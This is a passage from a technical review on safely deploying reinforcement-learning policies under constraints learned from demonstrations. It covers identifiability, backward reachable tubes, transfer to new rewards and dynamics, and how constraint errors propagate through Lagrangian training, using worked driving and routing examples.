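# Safe deployment of policies under uncertain learned constraints

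## Learned constraints and the two ways they can be wrong

In machine learning and robotics, a learned constraint is an estimate of which states, actions or trajectories an agent must avoid. An algorithm infers it from demonstrations by people who already follow the rule, or from their judgements about what is acceptable. The true constraint is the rule those people follow, which is not given to the algorithm. Engineers enforce the estimate by training a controller under it, planning routes that satisfy it, or blocking actions that violate it. The system's safety depends on where the estimate differs from the true constraint, and in which direction.

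### Rewards, costs and budgets

Most work on the subject starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step $t$, an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and action. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing the action in each state. Reinforcement learning methods search for a high-reward policy by trial and error.

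A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a budget $d$. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. If the cost is 1 when the agent does something forbidden and 0 otherwise, the second sum counts the forbidden acts in a trajectory, with later ones discounted.

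A policy can stay within a budget for expected cost even if some trips go badly wrong. Suppose it incurs no cost on 99 trips in 100 and a cost of 10 on the remaining one. Its expected cost is 0.1, which meets a budget of 0.1. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this standard definition of safety and states explicitly that the budget limits expected cost and gives no guarantee for individual trajectories.

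A soft constraint keeps the average cost across trajectories within a budget, while a hard constraint must hold on every trajectory. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write the hard version as a condition that must hold with probability one at every step. The two versions are equivalent when the budget is zero, because costs that cannot be negative average zero only if a trajectory costs nothing with probability one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard if its budget equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, and soft if the budget is larger. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes an intermediate form, in which the total cost of a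 trajectory must stay within a threshold with probability one. Under that rule, a robot may scrape the wall a little on every run, as long as each run's total cost stays within the threshold.

### Why anyone infers a constraint

An engineer can type in a cost function that is known, but often nobody knows it in that form. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers, who settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars based on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms. Few drivers could write these limits down as a function, though they apply them every day. The survey by Liu and colleagues makes a similar case for medicine, where a treatment policy should avoid excessive doses and abrupt changes of dose, but much of the knowledge of what counts as excessive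 or abrupt comes from clinicians' experience.

Another argument for learning constraints is that a penalty may no longer keep the agent out of a forbidden place when the task changes. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, explains expert behaviour by fitting a reward function, so it would represent a forbidden place as a penalty. Liu and colleagues compare the two representations on a small route problem. A short road passes through a certain state and earns 10, a longer road avoids the state and earns 9, and the experts always take the longer one. Either a ban on the state or any penalty larger than 1 reproduces their choice. A penalty of 1.2, for example, lowers the short road's total to 8.8. If the task then changes so that the longer road earns only 8.6, the agent with the penalty switches to the short road and enters the state that the experts avoided, while the agent with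 the ban still takes the longer road.

A learned constraint carries over to every new task unchanged, however much reward it blocks there. This is a good reason to prefer constraints when the rule really is absolute, but a weaker one when the inference may be mistaken, because a false ban carries over in the same way.

### How the inference works

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the constraint of a CMDP from the behaviour of experts who obey it. In outline, it has three steps.

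1. Experts act. The algorithm receives their trajectories, together with the reward function that they were presumably maximising.
2. The algorithm works out which behaviour would have earned a high reward without the unknown constraint, and compares it with what the experts did.
3. It fits a constraint that forbids the high-reward behaviour they declined and leaves their own trajectories legal.

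The second and third steps usually repeat. Once the algorithm forbids the first shortcut, the best remaining policy may use another that no expert took. The algorithm then forbids that one too, and continues until the policy it computes matches the demonstrations.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this reasoning into a calculation. It assumes that experts maximise reward well but imperfectly, following a trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward. A constraint rules out some trajectories and shifts their probability to the rest. The maximum-likelihood constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

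When experts give up reward by taking the long road, their choice is evidence that the short road is forbidden. If the short road has a reward of 10 and the long road 9, an unconstrained expert would take the long road about 27 per cent of the time, and the probability of five independent trips along it would be roughly 0.0014. If the short road is forbidden, that probability is 1, so the five trips are about 700 times more likely with the ban than without it.

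On its own, the calculation would forbid everything the experts did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding small constraints one at a time. They always add the one that removes the most remaining probability, and they stop when the next addition would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. This works for a finite list of states and actions. For continuous ones, such as positions and speeds, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network that scores how permissible each action is in each state.

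The method requires a known reward, because otherwise the algorithm could attribute a detour to the expert's preferences instead of a constraint. Even with a known reward, several constraints usually fit the same data. In Scobee and Sastry's version, every demonstration must also respect the constraint, and a single violation can lead the algorithm to infer a looser constraint than the true one. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticizes the assumptions that the reward is known and that all demonstrations come from one type of expert. Its method groups the experts by preference and infers one constraint that they share.

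Learning a constraint can itself be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues note that ICRL methods usually have to explore the environment during training, which may violate the constraint being learned, and that few of these methods have theoretical guarantees of accuracy. They instead generate higher-reward alternatives to the demonstrations inside a learned model of the system, so no robot has to carry them out.

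### What happens to the estimate afterwards

A learned constraint has three main uses, and they need different inputs.

Training a policy requires the learned cost function, a budget, a reward function and an environment or simulator. The trained policy then runs without any further check against the constraint, unless someone adds one.

The planner takes the constraint, a model of how the system moves, a reward and the current state, and returns a sequence of actions for the task. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, it returns the sequence with the highest total reward among those that obey the model and satisfy the constraint at every step.

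A safety filter works later still. Given the current state and an action proposed by another controller, it either allows the action or substitutes a different one. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns a constraint for such a filter. It first trains a classifier to separate the states that experts visit from those that a reward-seeking policy visits. It then uses the classifier to learn a control barrier function, which identifies the states from which a controller can still keep the system safe.

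### Violation and over-restriction

Let $C^*$ be the set of state-action pairs that the true constraint forbids and $\hat{C}$ the set that the learned constraint forbids. The learned constraint wrongly permits any pair that is in $C^*$ but not in $\hat{C}$, and the deployed agent commits a violation when it takes that action in that state. Pairs in $\hat{C}$ but not in $C^*$ cause over-restriction, where the agent gives up behaviour that the true constraint allows.

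Unless the learned forbidden set contains the true one or the reverse, a learned constraint allows some forbidden states and also forbids some allowed ones. This happened in an experiment by Scobee and Sastry in which 16 volunteers walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square and learned a reward from walks across the empty room. They then inferred constraints from the walks with the obstacle in place. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and forbade three empty ones. Catching the missing cells would have required a lower stopping threshold, which could have added more false ones.

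Scobee and Sastry note that the cells they marked made the unmarked ones unlikely to be visited. That is reasonable for people with the same start and goal, but a robot crossing the room for a different task might have good reason to pass through those unmarked cells.

Their simulations show where each error tends to come from. On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm missed a forbidden diagonal move because hardly any agent heading for that goal would have chosen it. False constraints came mostly from scarce data, and their share fell as demonstrations were added. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the inferred constraints could match the data closely even when many of them were false, so a close fit to the experts' behavior is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

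A rule can also be too strict in some situations and too lax in others because it is too simple. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the safe distance for a highway merge is shorter in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and longer in fast traffic and bad weather. A single distance learned from a mix of these scenes risks being too strict in the first case and too lax in the second. More demonstrations would not fix this if the rule cannot depend on the weather.

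Measuring the two errors requires knowing the true constraint, which nobody knows for real drivers. Liu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which they specify constraints by hand, train artificial experts to obey them, and hide the constraints from the learner. They report how often the learned policy breaks the true constraint in a trajectory and how much reward it collects before its first violation. Only the reward measure reflects over-restriction, and it is ambiguous because a policy can earn little either by being too cautious or by breaking the constraint early.

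### Too little data, or a random world

Uncertainty about what is safe has two sources, which call for different remedies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data: demonstrations cover only some of the possible situations, and the constraint model has to extrapolate to the rest. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. For example, the same braking action in the same state may sometimes stop the car sooner than at other times. More demonstrations can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they can only help measure aleatoric uncertainty.

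The two kinds of error are easy to confuse in the data. Suppose an expert driver skids on ice and ends up closer to the next car than she would ever choose to be. An algorithm that assumes a deterministic world has to conclude that this distance is allowed. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the likelihood method to account for chance. It treats an action as permissible if the probability that it leads to a forbidden state is below a threshold, and the algorithm estimates this threshold along with the constraint.

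Safety guarantees can also contain both kinds of uncertainty, one nested inside the other. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds expected cost, which averages over the randomness of the world. The bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of the learning process, where $\delta$ is a small number fixed in advance. A small $\delta$ makes it more certain that the bound holds, but it does not protect against a high cost on a single unlucky trip.

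### A car and its minimum gap

The later arguments use the example of a car that must keep a minimum gap to the vehicle in front. The expert drivers in the data never drove closer than 30 metres, and the car physically needs at least 18 metres. The demonstrations don't show where the true minimum lies between these figures, so we treat every value between 18 and 30 metres as equally likely. A gap of $g$ metres in that range is then too short with probability $(30-g)/12$.

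The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The probability in the formula is purely epistemic, because the true minimum is a fixed number that the learner does not know.

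## What demonstrations leave undecided about a constraint

In the car example, another million trips by the same drivers on the same roads might not reveal where the true minimum gap lies between 18 and 30 metres. They would show more precisely how often people leave a gap of 35 or 40 metres. But if nobody ever has a reason to go below 30, the recordings would be the same under a 20-metre rule as under a 28-metre rule.

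*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that when two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring constraints from demonstrations ill-posed for this reason.

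An expert's avoidance of a state is still evidence that the state is banned if entering it would have earned more reward, as with the short road in the earlier example. If the experts choose optimally, the remaining doubt is about states they did not enter and would have gained nothing by entering.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for each action that compares the expected total cost of taking the action once and then following the expert with the cost of following the expert throughout. If the expert sometimes takes the action, the two costs must be equal. If the expert never takes it even though it would bring more reward, the first cost must be strictly higher. If the expert never takes it and it would bring no extra reward, the first cost must not be higher. The expert's behaviour alone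 can't justify this last condition, because an expert has no reason to take such an action, whether or not it is forbidden. The condition rests on an assumption from earlier work, and it treats the action as permitted.

Other methods prohibit whatever the demonstrations leave undecided, as the maximum-likelihood calculation does without its stopping threshold. Kim and colleagues attribute this to entropy regularisation, a reward for randomness that gives the learner's policy some probability of visiting every reachable state.

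### The set of consistent constraints

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, keep every constraint that fits the demonstrations instead of picking one. They start from a family of possible constraints, each described by a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the positions of the sides of a box-shaped obstacle. A function $g(\kappa,\theta)$ is at most zero if the constraint allows $\kappa$ and positive if it forbids $\kappa$. Here $\kappa$ is whatever the constraint restricts, such as a position, a thrust or a gap between cars.

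Each demonstration has to pass a test of local optimality, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. It must obey the constraint, and no small permitted change may improve it by the demonstrator's own objective. The conditions give each constraint a multiplier, which measures how strongly it holds the trajectory back and is zero if the trajectory does not touch it. The consistent constraints are then

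$$\mathcal{F}_\theta=\{\theta:\ \text{every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions for some multipliers}\},$$

and they define two regions:

$$\mathcal{G}_{s}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}_\theta}\{\kappa: g(\kappa,\theta)\le 0\},\qquad \mathcal{G}_{\neg s}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}_\theta}\{\kappa: g(\kappa,\theta)>0\}.$$

The guaranteed-safe set $\mathcal{G}_{s}$ contains everything that all constraints consistent with the demonstrations allow, and the guaranteed-unsafe set $\mathcal{G}_{\neg s}$ contains everything they all forbid. Everything else is undecided, because some consistent constraints allow it and others forbid it.

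For the car, the family is "keep at least $m$ metres", and every $m$ from 18 to 30 is consistent. Gaps of 30 metres or more are surely safe, gaps under 18 are surely unsafe, and those in between are undecided. This assumes that the drivers had no wish to get closer. Suppose instead that one driver was in a hurry and would have gained from every metre closer, though her recorded trip could be the same. Stopping at 30 metres would then pass the optimality test only if the constraint required exactly that distance. The consistent set would shrink to the single value 30, and the undecided gaps would become surely unsafe.

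In an example from Chou and colleagues, a simulated quadrotor carries a load of unknown weight, which they model as an unknown limit on squared thrust. Squared thrust reaches 97.85 in the single demonstration, so values up to 97.85 are certainly safe. The KKT conditions also show that the limit did not restrict the quadrotor in this flight, and whether values between 97.85 and 100, the top of the range, are safe remains undecided. The same flight does not determine how far an obstacle extends in one direction.

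Their algorithm finds the whole set by searching for the largest box of parameter values that all pass the test, removing it, and repeating until nothing is left. They prove that the result covers every consistent constraint if the search ends, and that the search ends when the forbidden region is a union of boxes.

These guarantees hold only within the chosen family. In a simulated test with a robot arm, the family allowed only one box, and the arm bumped into an unmodelled obstacle. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method switched to a family with two boxes. If the arm had never touched the obstacle, the one-box family would still have fit the data, and the guaranteed-safe set could have included unsafe places.

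### When the demonstrations single out one constraint

Kim and colleagues ask what data would identify the constraint with certainty. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$, a vector whose $|S||A|$ entries give the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. The policy's expected cost is the dot product of $\rho_\pi$ with the vector of true costs $c^*$. Safe policies therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, and finding the boundary amounts to finding the constraint.

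Suppose a driver in one unchanging traffic situation can overtake, follow closely or hang back. Let $x$ be the share of time spent overtaking and $y$ the share spent following closely. The rest is spent hanging back, so $(x,y)$ fully describes the policy. Suppose the hidden rule is $2x+y\le 0.4$. A driver who would like to do more of both settles at $(0.1,\,0.2)$, on the boundary. The learner now knows one point on the boundary line but not its slope, since $x+y=0.3$ and $x+2y=0.5$ pass through the same point. A second driver with different preferences reaches the boundary at $(0.15,\,0.1)$. Only $2x+y=0.4$ passes through both points, so the two drivers together identify the rule. Cautious drivers at $(0.05,\,0.05)$ would not help locate the line, however many the learner observed.

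The general lemma requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be optimal for its own reward and must give up some of that reward because of the constraint. Each must also use every action at least occasionally, and no expert's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues conclude that $c^*$ is then unique up to scaling.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the lemma assumes the shares can vary independently. In a decision process, the shares must add up to one, and an agent can leave a state only as often as it enters it. Some changes to the costs therefore shift the total by the same amount for every policy, and demonstrations from any set of experts cannot reveal them. At best, the costs are unique up to such changes.

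Even with this correction, real data will seldom meet the conditions. A grid of 36 cells with four moves has 144 state-action pairs, so the lemma would require 144 suitably different experts, and continuous positions and speeds give infinitely many pairs. Every expert must also reach the constraint's limit, while careful people tend to leave a margin. A plain reward maximiser usually chooses a policy at a corner of the set of possible policies, which never uses some actions.

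Kim and colleagues call identifiability "too strong a goal" because it requires estimating the constraint everywhere, including places the agent would have no reason to visit in any task. In two of their simulations, they trained a four-legged robot under a speed limit or a boundary line. A single task was enough for the estimate to converge to the true value, because they searched only a very narrow family, constraints linear in the robot's velocity or position.

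One task was not enough for a flexible network to learn the walls of a maze. The simulated robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the experts went around them. Trained on one route, the network learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten networks trained on one route each, or taking their maximum, did no better. A single network trained on all ten routes recovered the maze approximately. The variety of tasks helped because each route showed that some of the walls suggested by the others were not there.

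### Rewards inferred under a known constraint

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, where the learner knows the constraint and infers the reward. Its theorems don't apply directly to learned constraints, but the ambiguity has the same source.

The paper's smallest example has one state and two actions, with true rewards of 0 and 2. The expert likes some randomness and would choose the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a rule caps this at 75 per cent. An observer who sees only the capped behaviour can't recover the true reward difference of 2, however long they watch, because any difference of about 1.1 or more would produce the same behaviour under the cap. An observer who ignored the cap would infer a difference of about 1.1 and wrongly predict that the expert will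 stay at 75 per cent after the cap is lifted.

The general theorem describes all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. When a constraint is active, adding any positive multiple of its cost to a fitting reward gives another fitting reward. So does potential shaping, which adds a value for the current state and subtracts the discounted value of the next one. These terms cancel over time, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, but they cancel only under the dynamics used to compute them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore prove, under some regularity conditions, that a learned reward carries over to all nearby dynamics and all constraint thresholds only if the data determine it up to an added constant. The data never do so when the family of rewards is unrestricted and there is more than one state. They also give a condition under which a restricted family makes the reward unique.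 An engineer can check this condition in advance when the dynamics and the constraints are known.

They tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas, and measured how far the learned behaviour differed from the expert's after they removed the restrictions. The difference was about one ten-millionth with a limited family of rewards, and 0.02 with a reward for every cell. When the learner also ignored the restrictions, its error was 0.009 in the original setting and 0.28 after the restrictions were removed. Its close fit to the demonstrations therefore did not show that the error would become about thirty times as large.

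They also show that, for an expert that prefers randomness in this way, a constraint has exactly the same effect as a penalty equal to its cost times a multiplier. If the reward is known, we can recover only that product from the demonstrations, not the cost itself. The multiplier depends on how much reward the expert could gain by violating the constraint, so a large learned cost may reflect a large potential gain rather than a dangerous state.

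### Failure that has happened and failure that is unavoidable

So far we have assumed that ideal data would reveal the true constraint. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that even ideal data would lead to a backward reachable tube instead of the failure set. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also includes the states from which the car can no longer avoid the tree, for instance because it is two metres away at full speed.

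1. The expert never enters the failure set.
2. From any state in the tube, every policy ends in the failure set, so an expert who never fails never enters the tube either. An expert who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, which lies inside it. The two rules therefore have the same optimal policies, whatever the objective.
3. The expert's objective includes a bonus for randomness, so the expert visits every state outside the tube with some positive probability.
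4. The learner starts with no constraint and has the same bonus, so its policy visits every state, inside the tube and outside.
5. A perfect classifier compares the two and gives each state $s$ the score $\log\big(\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)/\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)\big)$. The score is infinite where the expert never goes and finite everywhere else.

The states with an infinite score are then exactly the tube.

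The classifier marks every state the expert never visits, so it recovers the tube exactly only if the expert visits every safe state. Human drivers don't, so the classifier marks some safe states too. If the true minimum gap is 18 metres and nobody goes below 30, the method also forbids gaps between 18 and 30 metres. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee, but point out that demonstrations from many tasks relax the requirement, because the tasks only need to cover the safe states collectively.

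The second step also depends on the disturbances. The tube's definition assumes the worst possible wind or friction at every moment. An expert who meets milder conditions can cross the edge of the tube and survive, and a perfect classifier would then mark that state as allowed. In practice, the classifier is also imperfect. A network trained on finite data gives only finite scores, so someone has to choose a cut-off.

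The experiments used a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moved forward at a default speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 in each direction. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5, enough to back away from the obstacle against the disturbance. A less agile version could change its speed by only 0.7, so a disturbance from behind could still push it into the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues computed the tube for each car with a standard solver, and the less agile car had the larger one. They then learned a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals.

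The learned regions resembled the tubes and also differed between the cars. This supports the theory, but the evidence for the resemblance is mainly a visual comparison. According to the plot's caption, the accuracy scores use the failure set as the reference, rather than the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations hardly covered. They also suggest that earlier work could equate the learned constraint with the failure set because it often used agile systems, for which the two nearly coincide.

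### A new reward

If the task changes but the car and the true constraint stay the same, a correctly learned tube still works under the new reward, because avoiding the tube and avoiding the failure set lead to the same optimal policies for any objective.

The danger lies where the demonstrations don't show whether an action is allowed. Commuters have little to gain from driving with a 25-metre gap, so their trips contain no evidence about whether it is allowed. If a delivery company rewards every minute saved, its cars can gain from using that gap, and whether the learned constraint allows it depends on how the algorithm broke ties. If the constraint allows it, the cars will drive with gaps that nobody has tested. If the constraint forbids it, the company loses time and may never learn whether it had to.

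Kim and colleagues show that the learner does not need a complete constraint if new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. With enough sampled tasks, it can estimate how every candidate constraint would perform on average, and the resulting policy is nearly as safe as the experts and gets nearly as much reward. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but halving the tolerated error requires four times as many tasks. The safety and reward results are averages over tasks, so a policy can still do badly on a rare one. They also don't apply when the distribution of tasks changes, as when a car trained on commutes is used as an ambulance.

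Yue and colleagues ask whether it would be simpler to learn a correction to the reward instead of a constraint. Their bound on the number of samples is lower for the correction by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, up to constants, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. But a new reward can cancel the correction, just as a change of route cancelled the fixed penalty in the earlier road example. A transferred cost function preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share. The extra samples therefore seem worth collecting for an application whose rewards will change.

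### New dynamics

Changing the vehicle changes the tube itself. A car that brakes at $a$ metres per second squared needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop from speed $v$. If two cars approach a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, the one with good brakes ($a=8$) needs 25 metres to stop and the one with poor brakes ($a=5$) needs 40. We assume ideal demonstrations, so each learned constraint is exactly the tube of the car that produced it.

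A constraint learned from the car with good brakes allows 20 metres per second at a distance of 30 metres. If the car with poor brakes checks only whether its current state is allowed, it will continue until it can no longer stop in time. A constraint learned from the car with poor brakes forbids any distance under 40 metres at this speed, so the car with good brakes cannot use distances from 25 to 40 metres, even though they are safe for it.

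The permissive error disappears if the car plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes. If the weaker car brakes fully from 30 metres, it is still moving at about 16 metres per second when it is 16.7 metres from the obstacle, where it enters the region that the learned constraint forbids. A planner that must satisfy the constraint at every future step would therefore reject the 30-metre position from the start. Over-restriction in the reverse case remains, because the constraint still forbids the same states.

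Qadri and colleagues agree that there is no problem when the demonstrating car is so agile that its tube equals the failure set. But they claim that a constraint learned from a moderately agile car makes a less agile one too cautious, even when the less agile car plans with its own dynamics. This seems wrong for the systems they describe, which differ only in how strongly they can steer and accelerate. The more agile car can copy anything the less agile car does, so if the less agile car can escape from a state, that state is not in the more agile car's tube. A planner using the less agile car's dynamics would therefore avoid exactly that car's own tube.

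The learner's model of the dynamics can also be wrong. If it assumes better brakes than the demonstrator had, early braking looks like an attempt to avoid a large forbidden zone. Zhang and colleagues analyse how sensitive the recovered constraint is to such errors.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) aims to learn a constraint that still holds after such a change. Its method splits what it infers into a task reward and a remainder that should apply to every task, then reuses the remainder with new objects that have different dynamics. The tube result is a reason for caution because a remainder learned from positions and speeds could also depend on the old object's dynamics. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics, provided that the new system can match the expert's behaviour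 on those features.

They also propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. With the two cars above, this rule would forbid distances under 25 metres at 20 metres per second, which is the tube of the car with good brakes. Adding cars with worse brakes would not change this forbidden set. It approaches the failure set only if some demonstrators can stop almost at once.

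## How errors in the constraint become violations in the optimised policy

Most methods that infer a constraint produce a point estimate, a single learned cost function $\hat c$ that replaces the true cost $c^*$ during policy training. Because the training algorithm has no access to $c^*$, it cannot detect when $\hat c$ is too low for some action. The harm from such an error depends on how often the trained policy takes that action.

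### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to train a policy under a budget is to charge it for cost. The algorithm subtracts $\lambda\hat c$ from the reward, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost, and adjusts the price until spending matches the budget. Write $J(\pi,\hat c)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under $\hat c$, and $d$ for the budget. In the version that Kim and colleagues give, the steps are:

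1. Set $\lambda=0$.
2. Find the policy that maximises the total of $r-\lambda\hat c$.
3. Measure its cost $J(\pi,\hat c)$.
4. Replace $\lambda$ by $\lambda+\eta\,(J(\pi,\hat c)-d)$, or by zero if that is negative. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return a mixture of all the policies found, which picks one of them at random for each run.

In the earlier example, the short road earns 10 and the long road 9. Suppose the short road has a cost of 1 and the long road 0, with a budget of 0.2 per trip, and the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 with a step size of 0.5. The agent takes the short road and exceeds the budget by 0.8 each round, so the multiplier rises to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2. The short road is now worth only 8.8, so the agent switches to the long one. It is then under budget by 0.2 each round, and the multiplier falls in steps of 0.1. At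 0.9 the short road is worth more again, so the agent switches back and the multiplier rises to 1.3.

From then on the agent takes the short road in one round out of five, which gives an average cost of 0.2. But each policy has a cost of either 0 or 1, so an engineer who deploys only the last one may deploy a policy whose cost is five times the budget. Kim and colleagues damp these swings in practice with a variant of step 4 that also responds to how far the cost currently exceeds the budget and how fast that excess is changing.

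If the learned cost function $\hat c$ assigns the short road a cost of 0.15 instead of the true 1, the measured cost never exceeds the budget, so the Lagrange multiplier stays at zero and the agent takes the short road every time. If $\hat c$ assigns it 0.5, the multiplier settles near 2 and the agent takes the short road on 40 per cent of trips, incurring twice the permitted true cost.

Kim and colleagues remove the second problem by setting the budget to the experts' cost under the learned constraint. If the experts took the short road on a fifth of their trips, halving the learned cost also halves the budget, so the agent still takes that road a fifth of the time. An error in the overall scale of $\hat c$ therefore cancels, but an error that gives one forbidden action a lower cost than the rest does not.

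### From an error at each step to an error in the total

Suppose that $\hat c$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $c^*$ for every state and action. For any policy, the error in the total discounted cost is then at most

$$\big|J(\pi,\hat c)-J(\pi,c^*)\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\big|\hat c(s_t,a_t)-c^*(s_t,a_t)\big|\Big]\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\varepsilon\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

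With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total can be off by 1. Without discounting, the same error can add up to 10 over 1,000 steps.

The bound holds for every policy, including the one the optimiser chooses, but it requires a strong assumption. If the true cost is 1 for forbidden actions and 0 for the rest, a single misclassified action makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 1. The bound is then 100, the largest total cost any policy could have. The bound is therefore informative mainly for graded costs, such as the number of metres by which a car falls short of its minimum gap.

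Small underestimates of safety also accumulate. Some methods score a whole trajectory as $1-\prod_t\phi(s_t,a_t)$, where $\phi$ is the estimated probability that a step is safe. A trajectory of 100 safe steps, each with an estimate of 0.99, gets a cost of 0.63. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticise this formula because one doubtful step can give an entire trajectory a high cost, which leaves the agent little incentive to return to safety.

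The simulator may also be wrong even when the cost is accurate. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures the distance between two tasks as the largest gap between their rewards, costs, starting states or transition probabilities. Small transition errors can have a large effect because a wrong step changes everything that follows. For costs between 0 and 1, if the simulator gets the probability of any next event wrong by at most $\varepsilon_P$, the total cost can be off by a further $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_P=0.001$, this is 9.9, about ten times the effect of a one per cent error in the cost.

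### Tightening the budget

An engineer who knows $\varepsilon$ can subtract the possible error from the budget and train the policy to satisfy

$$J(\pi,\hat c)\;\le\; d-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Its true cost is then at most $d$. In the numerical example, a true budget of 5 becomes a training budget of 4.

The tightened problem may have no solution. Suppose the safest policy has a true cost of 3.5, well within the original budget. Its learned cost could be as high as 4.5, and then there may be no policy that satisfies the tightened limit of 4. A solution always exists if the safest policy has a true cost of 3 or less. To guarantee a solution in general, some policy must satisfy the true constraint with $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to spare. The factor of two appears because the engineer has already lowered the budget by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the error can raise the policy's learned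 cost by up to the same amount.

In optimisation theory, Slater's condition requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with a positive margin. Ni and Kamgarpour assume a stronger version, in which one policy satisfies the constraint with the same positive margin in every task of a family. Their example is a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task.

A margin also limits how much reward is lost by tightening the constraint. Suppose the best policy uses the whole budget of 5 and a more careful one has a true cost of 1. Tossing a coin before each run to choose between them gives a true cost of 3 and a learned cost of at most 4. The tightened problem therefore allows this mixture, so its best solution earns at least the average of the two policies' rewards.

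Lowering the training budget to allow for error does not work for a hard constraint. The true budget is zero, so the lowered budget is negative, and no policy can meet it because costs are never negative. A margin for a hard constraint has to be applied elsewhere, for example by also forbidding a strip of states around the learned boundary.

Kim and colleagues ran into a related problem in their experiments. Early in training, the learned constraint can be so poor that the experts have almost no cost under it. A budget equal to the experts' cost is then so tight that the policy learns nothing. They therefore added an allowance to the budget and gradually reduced the allowance to zero during training, so the policies from the early rounds ran under a looser limit than the experts' cost.

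### Errors where the experts rarely went

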